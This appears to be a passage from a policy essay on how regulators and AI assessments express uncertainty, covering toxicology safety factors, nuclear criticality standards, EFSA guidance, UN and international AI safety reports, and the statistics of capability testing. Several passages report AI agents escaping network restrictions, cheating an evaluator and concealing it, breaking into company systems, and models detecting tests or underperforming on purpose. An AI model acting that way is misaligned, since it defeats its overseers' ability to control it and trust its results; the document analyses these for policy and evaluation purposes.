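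The bound also covers only some kinds of error. EPA's version assumes that the fitted curve has the right shape. More and colleagues average over 16 curves, which accounts for some of that uncertainty, but averaging can't correct for a flawed experiment. In a study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, all the female rats on the highest dose had died by week 69. That group had fewer tumours than the groups on lower doses, presumably because its rats had less time to develop them. If the data are too poor to fit any curve, EPA may fall back on the old method, so the worst studies can still lead to lenient limits.

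### The factor of ten

Regulators usually divide a lower bound from a rat study by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 for food additives in 1954, relying more on judgement than on measurement. American regulations still limit an additive to one-hundredth of the highest dose shown to be harmless to animals, unless someone submits evidence that justifies a different factor.

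The obvious criticism is that the factors of ten are arbitrary. People might be twice as sensitive as rats to one chemical and thirty times as sensitive to another, and no experiment showed that ten was the right allowance for both. Toxicologists have since collected data that make ten look reasonable for many chemicals, but the factor was chosen before those data existed.

Multiplying the factors also makes the result more cautious than any one of them. Suppose one factor of ten covers differences between species for 95% of chemicals, and another covers differences between people for 95%. If the two differences are independent and log-normal, each centred on no difference, the combined factor of 100 is enough for about 99% of chemicals. A third factor of ten, for some other gap in the data, would raise this to about 99.8%. Officials who thought they were choosing 95% would have chosen a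 much stricter standard without discussing it.

The factor reflects how much is known about a particular chemical only if better data can replace the default of 100. More and colleagues allow chemical-specific factors as well as the defaults. If measurements showed that people were at most three times as sensitive as rats to the chemical in the example, the factor would drop from 100 to 30, and the limit from the small study would rise from 0.26 to about 0.86.

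The practice is crudest when a study finds harm at every dose tested. Under the old method, officials divide the lowest of those doses by an additional factor of up to ten. EPA notes that this method does not account for how many animals responded at that dose, so a dose that harmed a sixth of them could get the same factor as one that harmed nearly all.

### Putting the statistics in the rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has written a statistical standard into binding law. Operators must store reactor fuel so that a chain reaction can't start by accident. Engineers describe this risk with *k*, the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost, and a reaction sustains itself when *k* is 1 or above. Under the commission's *Criticality accident requirements*, *k* for fresh fuel in racks flooded with pure water must not exceed 0.95, "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence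 level".

The two 95s are usually read as covering different kinds of uncertainty. The first covers chance variation, for example in how the fuel and racks were made, by requiring at least 95% of cases to meet the limit. The second covers limited knowledge by requiring the engineers to be 95% confident that the first condition holds.

One common way to meet such a standard is to simulate *n* randomly chosen cases and look at the worst. The chance that all of them fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^*n*, so the worst case reaches that percentile with a confidence of

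1 − 0.95^*n*.

The confidence first exceeds 95% at *n* = 59, so the design passes if all 59 cases are within the limit. With only 30 cases, the confidence would be 79%, and the design would fail even if all 30 were within the limit. An official can check this without having to judge the neutron physics.

The rule also varies the safety margin with the situation. Some operators rely on boron dissolved in the water around spent fuel to absorb neutrons. For them, *k* must stay at or below 0.95 with the boron and below 1 without it, so the margin is thinner when something has already gone wrong.

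A 95% standard is only as reliable as the model used to show compliance, as the NRC found with its rule on emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Operators may show this with a deliberately conservative model or with a realistic one that accounts for uncertainty (NRC, 2005). With a realistic model, the rule requires a "high level of probability" that the cladding will stay below the limit, and NRC guidance treats 95% as high enough.

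Westinghouse's realistic model did not explicitly account for fuel conducting heat less well as it ages. In 2012 Xcel Energy reported the consequences for its Prairie Island plant in Minnesota in *Fuel Pellet Thermal Conductivity Degradation and Peaking Factor Burndown*. A deliberately cautious correction raised the calculated temperature from 1,765°F to 1,992°F in one reactor and from 1,623°F to 1,963°F in the other. The model's statistical treatment of uncertainty could not account for an effect that had been left out. The reactors still complied because their original calculated temperatures were hundreds of degrees below the limit.

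### Deciding who has to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Let *q* be the probability that a product is dangerous and *s* the standard. If the regulator bears the burden, it may restrict the product only when *q* ≥ *s*. If the firm bears it, the firm may sell only when *q* ≤ 1 − *s*. With a standard of 50%, the burden decides only exact ties. With a standard of 95%, it decides every case where *q* is between 5% and 95%. The laboratory trial of novices, with its 85.5% probability that AI helped, would fall in that range, so neither an official trying to prove that the models helped nor a developer trying to prove that they didn't would meet the standard.

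EU chemicals law requires firms to register safety data before they make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year, a principle known as "no data, no market". For chemicals already on sale, the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden largely on the regulator. EPA generally had to show that a chemical might be risky, or that people were heavily exposed to it, before it could require tests, so it often needed some data before it could demand more. This gave manufacturers that knew little about their products a good reason not to test them. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, partly because the agency had not shown, after ten years of work on the ban, that milder measures would be inadequate. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

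Shifting the burden of proof to firms can also go wrong if the rule doesn't say what proof is enough. No study can prove that a chemical is harmless. Even if all 50 animals in a study stay healthy, the true rate of illness could still be 7%. The fuel storage rule handles this problem well. An operator must normally maintain a system that can detect an accidental chain reaction, but can go without one if it meets the limits on *k* and several other conditions, including having ordinary radiation monitors. In effect, the law presumes that a chain reaction is possible and specifies how to rebut that presumption.

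### Duties that grow with the evidence

Restrictions are burdensome, so it makes sense to require something less burdensome while the evidence is weak. The NRC's cooling rule does this for errors that operators find in their own safety calculations.

| What the operator finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| An error that affects the calculated temperature | Report it at least once a year |
| Errors that add up to more than 50°F | Report within 30 days, with a schedule for reanalysis or other action |
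| A corrected temperature above the 2,200°F limit | Propose immediate steps to comply |

Under the 50°F test, operators add up the sizes of the errors and ignore their direction. An error of 30°F upwards and another of 30°F downwards leave the calculated temperature unchanged, but they count as 60°F and trigger the 30-day report. Errors that cancel are still a reason to trust the model less, so the duty to report depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the estimate.

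The NRC also varied its response to ageing fuel according to reactors' calculated temperatures. It had warned the industry about the problem in 2009, and in December 2011 Westinghouse told the agency that the effect could exceed 100°F. In February 2012 the NRC sent a letter requiring analyses from the operators of 11 reactors whose calculated temperatures were above 2,000°F. If the analyses did not show that the reactors complied, staff would recommend operating restrictions. Operators of reactors with calculated temperatures below 2,000°F received the letter only for information. *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation* (Lyon, 2012), an NRC email, tells the owner of one such reactor, Watts Bar Unit 1, that it is receiving the news "for awareness".

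The weakness was that the NRC sorted reactors by their calculated temperature, which was the number in doubt. The 2,000°F line left 200°F of room below the limit, which looked ample for an effect of "more than 100°F". Seven months later, the corrections at Prairie Island came to 227°F and 340°F. Either correction would have put a reactor calculated at 1,990°F over the limit, even though the NRC would not have asked its operator for an analysis in February. The operator would still have had to report the error under the general rule, which is a good argument for having both that rule and targeted requests for analysis.

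### Dates and triggers for revision

A rule based on limited evidence should change when the evidence does. Drafters can provide for this by requiring a review on a fixed date or after a specific event, such as the 30-day report. If they choose a fixed date, the consequences of officials missing it matter at least as much as the date itself.

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years. EPA has often been late, and the old standard stays in force until the review is done, so delay helps whoever prefers the old standard. The EU approves a new pesticide ingredient for at most ten years, and the approval lapses unless officials renew it. Delay should therefore hurt the manufacturer, which gives the company a reason to submit its data on time. But officials can extend an approval if the manufacturer isn't to blame for the delay, as they did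 for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022 when the scientific review ran late.

The NRC's cooling rule also shows how slowly a revision can move. Research that the agency summarized in 2008 had found new ways cladding can become brittle during an accident. NRC staff checked the operating reactors, concluded that they had enough safety margin, and decided no immediate action was necessary. That margin gave the agency time to consider new criteria, but it also removed much of the pressure to finish them. The proposal to update the criteria, NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, appeared in the official gazette in March 2014, about six years after the research summary.

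### A statement of uncertainty beside the rule

Sometimes the rule has to be a plain yes or no, and the uncertainty can only go in a document published with it. EFSA has the most developed system for this. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires every EFSA assessment to list its sources of uncertainty and describe their combined effect on the conclusion, with a probability where possible.

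EFSA's scale is adapted from the IPCC's, with two changes that the experiments on probability words support. The ranges don't overlap, so "likely" means 66–90% instead of 66–100%, and reports must always print the range beside the word. People who read both organizations' reports have to remember that "likely" has two meanings, but EFSA's reports at least show which range applies.

EFSA also has no separate scale for confidence in a probability. Assessors who doubt their estimate are supposed to widen it, for example from "5–10%" to "1–33%". Benford and colleagues say this avoids an infinite regress of probabilities about probabilities, the problem Rudner raised against Jeffrey. But the reader can't tell whether a wide range reflects poor evidence or a cautious assessor.

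The guidance includes a simple way to combine uncertainties. Suppose the chance that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram is below 10%, and the chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kilograms of it a day is below 5%. Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams a day only if at least one of those two figures is exceeded, so the chance that it does is below 10% + 5% = 15%. This holds whether or not the two quantities are related, which is useful because assessors seldom know if they are.

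Assessors may not call a source of uncertainty "minor" or "negligible" if they could not quantify it. An assessor who can say it is minor knows something about its size and should include it in the probability.

Some laws require an unqualified conclusion, such as "safe". Assessors may give one if they and the decision-makers have agreed what probability counts as practical certainty, and the assessed probability reaches that threshold. If it doesn't, they must report that they cannot conclude. This works badly for cases near the threshold. If the threshold is 95%, a product with a 94% probability of being safe is reported as "inconclusive", as is one with a 50% probability, and only someone who reads the supporting analysis can tell them apart.

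It is less clear whether officials do read it. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* reports that risk managers at a 2021 training workshop said accessible information about uncertainty was useful. That is mildly encouraging, but people at a workshop on uncertainty are likely to say so, and their comments don't show that any decision changed.

### Objections

Most of these devices for tying a rule to how much is known are quite precise. An inspector can check whether a limit is one-hundredth of a dose, whether a report arrived within 30 days, or whether all 59 simulated cases passed. Some are too vague to enforce. A firm and an official can argue for years about "a high level of probability", just as governments can about due diligence. The NRC's cooling rule limits the damage from a vague phrase by leaving it in the law and putting the 95% figure in guidance, which is easier to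 change.

A 95% standard costs more to enforce than a speed limit. An official can check a car's speed with a radar gun, but checking the standard requires people who can examine the model and ask what it leaves out. A regulator without such people would probably do better with a cruder limit and a bigger margin.

The complaint that these numbers hide political choices is harder to answer. In the example with two laboratories, the small study's limit was 0.26 with a 95% bound, but it would be 0.30 with a 90% bound and 0.20 with a 99% bound. The choice of bound determines how risk is divided between consumers and manufacturers, but it looks like a statistical setting, and few legislators would think to ask about it. The choice of a 10% response matters too. EPA says that analysts should justify that choice case by case, and that it has no guidance on how to make it for particular uses.

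One remedy is to choose the level of protection openly and derive the number from it. Benford and colleagues describe how to do this for standard procedures. Decision-makers specify their goal and how probable achieving it must be. Assessors then work out whether a given safety factor meets that standard, and change it if it doesn't. A parliament could say that it wants a 95% chance of protecting 99% of people, and toxicologists could do the calculations. Publishing the best estimate beside the bound would also let anyone see how much of a limit is caution. I don't expect this to expose every choice, given how many small ones Douglas found in a single rat study, but it would expose the largest.

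Provisional limits can also deter investment, because a company that builds a factory to meet today's limit could lose money if officials tighten it in five years. But a regulator who can never revise a limit has reason to set a strict one from the start, so a provisional limit should be compared with a strict permanent limit rather than the lenient one usually assumed. Suppose building to the strict limit now would cost $5 million more, while converting the factory later would cost $15 million. If there is a 20% chance that the evidence will require the conversion, the expected cost of a provisional limit is $3 million, and the company should prefer it. If the chance is above one in three, the company should prefer the strict limit now.

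Regulators can also limit how often a revision reopens earlier assessments. When EFSA changed its statistical method in 2022, More and colleagues did not call for a general re-evaluation of earlier assessments, in particular where people's exposure was clearly below the safe level, for example by more than a factor of ten. Only substances with exposure close to that level were likely to need reassessment. This works for chemicals because their toxicity doesn't change and studies accumulate slowly. For a product that changes every few months, an event such as a new test result or release is a better trigger for review than a fixed date.

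## How international AI assessments express uncertainty

Two groups of experts now review AI research for governments around the world. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK commissioned at a 2023 summit with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The other is a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Both groups are open about what they don't know, but they mostly describe it in ordinary prose and seldom say what probability a word like "likely" stands for.

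### The International AI Safety Report

Under the procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should try to reach a consensus, but may record dissenting views if they can't. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel dissented in the interim edition of May 2024, objecting that its tone was too negative, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. An objection to tone is hard to use because readers can't tell which findings the representative would have changed.

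The first full edition, in January 2025, reported a more specific disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI. As quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. Readers don't learn how many experts held each view, or whether "modest" means 1% or 20%. A regulator whose threshold for acting is 5% would act at 20% but not at 1%.

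The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), adds several features for dealing with uncertainty. Each section lists gaps in the evidence. The writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on capability forecasts, and they include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress. They also describe in prose how the evidence differs between risks, which is close to the evidence half of an IPCC confidence rating. The evidence is now robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

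However, the summary and introduction don't define a scale for likelihood or confidence, and some of their statements about the future could hardly turn out wrong. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible" that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every possible outcome. If they had put the chances at, say, 15%, 50% and 35%, a government could have planned around those estimates and critics could have checked them in 2030. Bengio and colleagues also explain that governments wanted the report so that institutions could respond to risks in proportion to their "severity and likelihood", which is difficult without an estimate of likelihood.

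### The UN panel's preliminary report

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers benefits as well as risks and has no likelihood or confidence scale either. The panel describes the content as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect every member to endorse every point. Its mandate includes documenting disagreements between scientists, but readers can't tell which points some members rejected.

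The panel gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, for different reasons. Economists disagree about whether AI will raise economy-wide productivity because they make different assumptions about how firms will adopt it. Nobody has standard measurements of AI's environmental effects. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The other four areas are jobs, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and effects on individuals and society. A legislature can help with some of these gaps, for example by requiring data centres to report their energy use, but reporting requirements won't settle how AI will affect productivity in the 2030s.

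Loss of control is not among the seven items on the list, although experts disagree about it more sharply than about most of them. Elsewhere the panel writes that this risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, but it does not estimate how large the risk was before or is now.

The panel expresses uncertainty best when it discusses economic forecasts. It sets estimates side by side, from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply, and it names the assumptions behind the extreme case. This is close to what Manski wanted from budget forecasters. But even here, the main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity growth by 2030, while the footnote gives the same figure as total productivity growth from all sources.

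Other findings changed between the body of the report and its executive summary:

| Body of the report | Executive summary |
|---|---|
| Automated laboratories collect over ten times as much data in materials discovery | They discover materials over ten times as fast |
| About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared with 1945 |
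| AI can cut the work of screening research papers by about 60% in some settings | AI may have cut this work by about 60% in some settings |

The first change matters most, since a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without finding ten times as many useful materials. The third change makes the claim slightly more cautious, so the summary doesn't always exaggerate. Bargaining between governments changed the IPCC's headline in 2021, but it is an unlikely cause here because the panel had full control over the text. The writers were probably just condensing in a hurry.

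On jobs, the panel cites a US study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. It interprets the difference as evidence that one technology can have different effects under different institutions, but the studies might also disagree because they used different methods or looked at different workers. The panel later lists jobs among the areas where research allows no clear conclusion. If it had been required to label its interpretation "medium confidence" or "low confidence", it might have noticed that the interpretation is hard to reconcile with this later statement.

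### Declining to give a probability

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (September 2026), covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control, according to its web page.

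In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that it doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is useful because it stops readers from taking "we don't know" to mean "it's safe". But a regulator still has to weigh some probability against the downsides of acting, and will have to get that probability from another source.

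The panel could have asked its 40 members for their estimates and published the spread without claiming to know the answer. If half had answered below 1% and a quarter above 20%, governments would have learned that a regulator with a 5% threshold could not rely on expert agreement. The panel could also have used the nested ranges that Bradley, Helgeson and Hill recommend.

Any such number would first need an agreed definition. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The agents at OpenAI might have met the second definition for a time, but people stopped them, so they never met the first. An expert could therefore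 hold the same beliefs about AI and give quite different probabilities under the two definitions.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief misreads its evidence. They object to the panel's choice of this incident as its first subject, because that choice presents an ordinary failure of security and oversight as a new kind of danger from AI agents. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives, as when the brief suggests that agents "willingly" risked losing their own reward to help other agents. They think the written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context.

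This objection applies much more to the agents' motives than to their actions. Investigators can establish that agents got around a network restriction without deciding what the agents wanted. An assessment with confidence levels could have assigned high confidence to its claims about actions and lower confidence to its claims about motives, which would have answered part of the criticism. Tucker and colleagues are themselves very confident about motives, since they treat it as well known that these systems have no intentions.

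They also quote the brief's statement that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction is available, and call this a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern. In their view, companies' liability for misconduct is already enough reason to act, without relying on a contested catastrophe. This argument works for duties that the harm already done would justify. It works less well for losses too large for one company to pay, which the brief mentions as a difficulty for liability law, because the case for acting on those depends on how likely they are.

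### An intelligence agency's yardstick

British intelligence analysts do attach numbers to predictions about AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assessed how AI would affect hacking in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). It used the "probability yardstick", a scale that analysts across the British government share:

| Term | Probability |
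|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Remote chance | 0–5% |

The centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of hacking operations more effective. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences didn't keep up, but thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before then. Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The intelligence analysts were willing to make predictions that could prove wrong, but this doesn't show that they know more, because the two assessments answer different questions.

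The yardstick's ranges don't overlap, which avoids one source of confusion in the IPCC's scale. But there are gaps between them, so an analyst has no exact term for a probability of 78%. The two scales also often use different terms for the same probability. The IPCC can call a 5% chance "unlikely", while an intelligence analyst would call it a "remote chance".

Undefined words hide even larger differences. Tucker and colleagues quote the UN brief as reporting that some experts consider extinction or marginalisation plausible, while others dismiss these outcomes as "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, but someone who gave extinction a 15% chance would not be dismissing it. The experts probably meant a much lower probability, but the brief's readers have to guess.

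### How one finding changed

In the executive summary of its July report, the UN panel carefully limits its claim about the speed of progress. It cites "one study" which found that the length of "certain software tasks" leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel writes that if this continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

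Reuters summarized the report on the day it came out, in a story The Express Tribune ran as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). UN News covered the launch in *'The science is here'*. Five days later, Secretary-General António Guterres described the pace of AI to governments in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

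| Version | Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in The Express Tribune | AI's "task complexity" is doubling every four to seven months, potentially allowing it to do work that takes humans days or weeks | "One study", "certain software tasks", the limit to leading systems, and the limit to programmers' work |
| UN News | Agents "will soon complete" tasks that take programmers days or weeks | The study, the doubling time, and "if this rate of improvement continues" |
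| Guterres, in Xinhua | AI is advancing "at runaway speed" | Any figure, source or kind of task |

Guterres may not have had this study in mind, so the last row is a looser comparison than the others. Reuters's use of "complexity" is defensible, since the panel uses that word in a caption. Reuters also kept some doubt by writing "potentially", but that word doesn't show that the forecast depends on a trend continuing.

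Dropping "certain software tasks" probably does the most harm. A reader told that AI's task complexity is doubling could reasonably expect medical translation to improve at the same speed. The same UN report describes a system that translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and it cites research showing that the gap between widely used and neglected languages isn't narrowing. Dropping "one study" matters less, because the panel also shows a second measure of progress, an index of about 40 tests, which has also sped up since 2024.

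Even careful readers may misunderstand the range. "Four to seven months" looks like uncertainty about a single rate, but a chart in the report shows two rates, one after the other. Task length first doubled every 6.6 months and, since October 2024, every 4.6 months. With a doubling time of *d* months, task length grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

That is about 3.5 for the earlier rate and 6.1 for the later one. A planner who took the middle of the range would underestimate recent progress. METR, the evaluation group that produces these estimates, has since put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). This is faster than any rate in the range and corresponds to roughly tenfold growth a year.

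Officials also overstated how firmly the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had established the findings in its *Preliminary Report*. In a United Nations press text, technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called the realities in the report, including AI's potential to displace workers, "independently verified". But the panel had reviewed other people's research, and effects on jobs were among the areas where it could reach no clear conclusion. The panel made a smaller change of this kind in its own publicity. It wrote in the report that governance and evaluation methods "are not keeping pace" with AI, but the central warning on the report's web page is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace", which sounds as if nobody could fix the problem.

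The September brief was reported in a similar way. Its press release includes the panel's refusal to predict severe loss of control, but also the line that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua quoted the panel accurately, but its report, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), put the second statement in the headline and left out the first. When a press release contains both a vivid sentence and a careful one, its writers can expect the vivid one to become the headline.

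### Should AI assessments adopt a calibrated scale?

A shared scale would make assessments comparable. In 2025, experts' views on loss of control ranged from "implausible" to "likely", and in 2026, their views on human marginalisation or extinction ranged from "highly unlikely" to "plausible". Readers of an annual report should be able to tell whether experts have become more worried, but they can't tell from these words, partly because the two reports describe different outcomes. A shared scale would also make authors more accountable, particularly if they had to keep the kind of traceable account that Moss and Schneider asked for.

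The third benefit is that people could later score the predictions. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. With "unlikely" read as 30%, the British prediction about automated attacks scores 0.09 if no such attack occurs before 2027 and 0.49 if one does. One result proves little, because events with a 30% chance do happen. But over a hundred such predictions, assessors would find out whether their "unlikely" events happened about 30 times or 60.

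Scoring a forecast also requires a clearly defined event. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems acted without step-by-step human direction, but they did so during tests, and no attacker had sent them. Whether this counts as a fully automated advanced attack depends on how those terms are defined, and probability scales don't include such definitions.

Critics of a confidence scale can object that the evidence is too thin, so confidence would be low almost everywhere and readers would learn nothing from the label. This would affect the report by Bengio and colleagues more than most, because it deliberately concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI, where understanding is weakest. However, they already distinguish robust evidence from theory, so the ratings would not all be the same. Authors could also leave out the probability where the evidence is weak, as the IPCC's guidance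 allows. If many findings were still rated "low confidence", the authors could print the reason beside the rating, such as "one small trial" or "only company data". Experiments by Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that readers can use this kind of detail.

AI also changes faster than the climate. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports, while the UN panel's doubling range was out of date within five months. This is a good reason to date every estimate and revise it often, but a weak argument against using numbers, because prose goes out of date just as quickly and it is harder to notice when it has.

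False precision is a more serious worry. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and a figure like 10% can hide almost complete ignorance, as Lohn's two experts showed. The probability of a distant disaster also depends on what governments do in the meantime. The IPCC handles a similar problem by assuming an emissions path and giving the likelihood of each temperature on that path. AI assessors could use the OECD's scenarios in the same way, estimating how likely a given harm is if progress stalls and if it accelerates. For extinction, publishing the spread of expert opinion is probably more honest than using a calibrated likelihood term, which would suggest that the panel had measured the risk.

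Pouget and colleagues warn that politicians who help draft an assessment may dilute its findings, particularly when "assigning likelihoods to future scenarios". Their paper, which came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes two assessments. Governments would take part in a broad UN report modelled on the IPCC, which would be slow but politically legitimate. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on advanced AI and do the forecasting. The paper doesn't propose a calibrated scale for either report.

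Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity and control their own text, without line-by-line approval by governments. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led UN process, partly because it would lose the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. But the UN's design prevents delegates from bargaining over "likely" and "very likely" as they do at the IPCC. Both AI assessments could therefore adopt a scale for such terms without first persuading nearly 200 governments.

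The assessments could begin with checkable near-term claims, such as this invented example: "By July 2027, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete will very likely (90–100%) have at least doubled (medium confidence, because the tests cover few kinds of work)." A journalist could still shorten this to "AI is doubling", just as Reuters dropped qualifiers that the UN panel had written in plain English. But a legislator who checked the original would find a date, a probability and a reason for doubt, and could schedule the rule's first review for July 2027.

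## Capability reports: from test results to "we cannot rule it out"

Assessors who predict how fast AI agents will improve depend on test results from capability reports, in which developers and outside evaluators describe what a model can do and the tests behind each claim. A regulator needs to know what a model will do for millions of users, some of them malicious. Even a carefully measured test score is an uncertain guide to that, though it looks firmer than a panel's "likely" because someone counted the right answers.

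### What an error bar covers

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems about handling pathogens. With another hundred problems of the same kind, it might have solved 35 or 46. The usual 95% error bar, about 30% to 50% here, covers this sampling error. Using four hundred problems would narrow it to about 35% to 45% but would not reduce three other errors, which may be larger.

The testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, a task that evaluators call elicitation. A score depends on the model's instructions, its tools, its computing budget and the software that lets it work in steps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models' results on the same tasks with METR's old and new versions of that software. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old version. On METR's main measure, GPT-4o's measured ability fell by about a third with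 the new version and o3's by about a sixth, although the models had not changed. Both versions were built by professionals who wanted the models to do well. Testers with less skill or money will get lower scores, which makes a model look safer, while an attacker may spend months finding methods that the testers missed.

The test may also differ from real use. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. Test scores can also understate what people can do with a model, because real users may have equipment, colleagues and other software that the testers didn't.

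Finally, the model may detect the test and behave differently. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test a thousand times would have narrowed the error bar without correcting the result.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, another AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so. It also caught many cases of cheating, which inflates scores. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers, which Tucker and colleagues doubt.

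### When the test finds nothing

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never gives usable instructions for a weapon. The true rate might still be above zero. If *p* is that rate and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

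*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. The nuclear engineers who need 59 clean simulations use the same equation, but they fix *p* at 5% and solve for *n*.

This is a classical bound, so it doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. A bound of 1% may not be reassuring either. If people asked the model for such instructions a thousand times a day, the test result would be compatible with ten dangerous answers a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean trials.

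The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. Testers often write 30 requests and send each one ten times, but a model may treat a given request the same way every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on ordinary software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. If repeated requests always get the same response, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the bound rises to 10%. Grading errors can also raise the bound, which doubles if graders notice only half of the dangerous answers.

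More trials can't repair a test that leaves out part of real use. Let *s* be the share of real use that the tests missed entirely, such as long sessions in which the model uses outside tools. The tests put no limit on the rate in those sessions, so the most that anyone can conclude is

overall rate ≤ (1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*.

If the tests missed 10% of use, 300 clean trials give a bound of 10.9%, and 3,000 clean trials give 10.1%. The extra 2,700 trials lower the bound by only 0.8 percentage points, so the testers should have spent the money on long sessions instead. If the model recognises every test and behaves well only then, *s* is effectively 100% and the bound is useless to a regulator.

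A capability report could put most of this in one line, such as "no dangerous answers to 300 different single requests (upper bound 1%); long sessions not tested". A drafter who reads only "the model gave no dangerous answers" can't tell that long sessions were not tested.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR publishes its method, its error bars and much of its data, so outsiders can see how much a well-known estimate depends on the choices behind it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Because the horizon measures task difficulty, a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours. When it succeeds at a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

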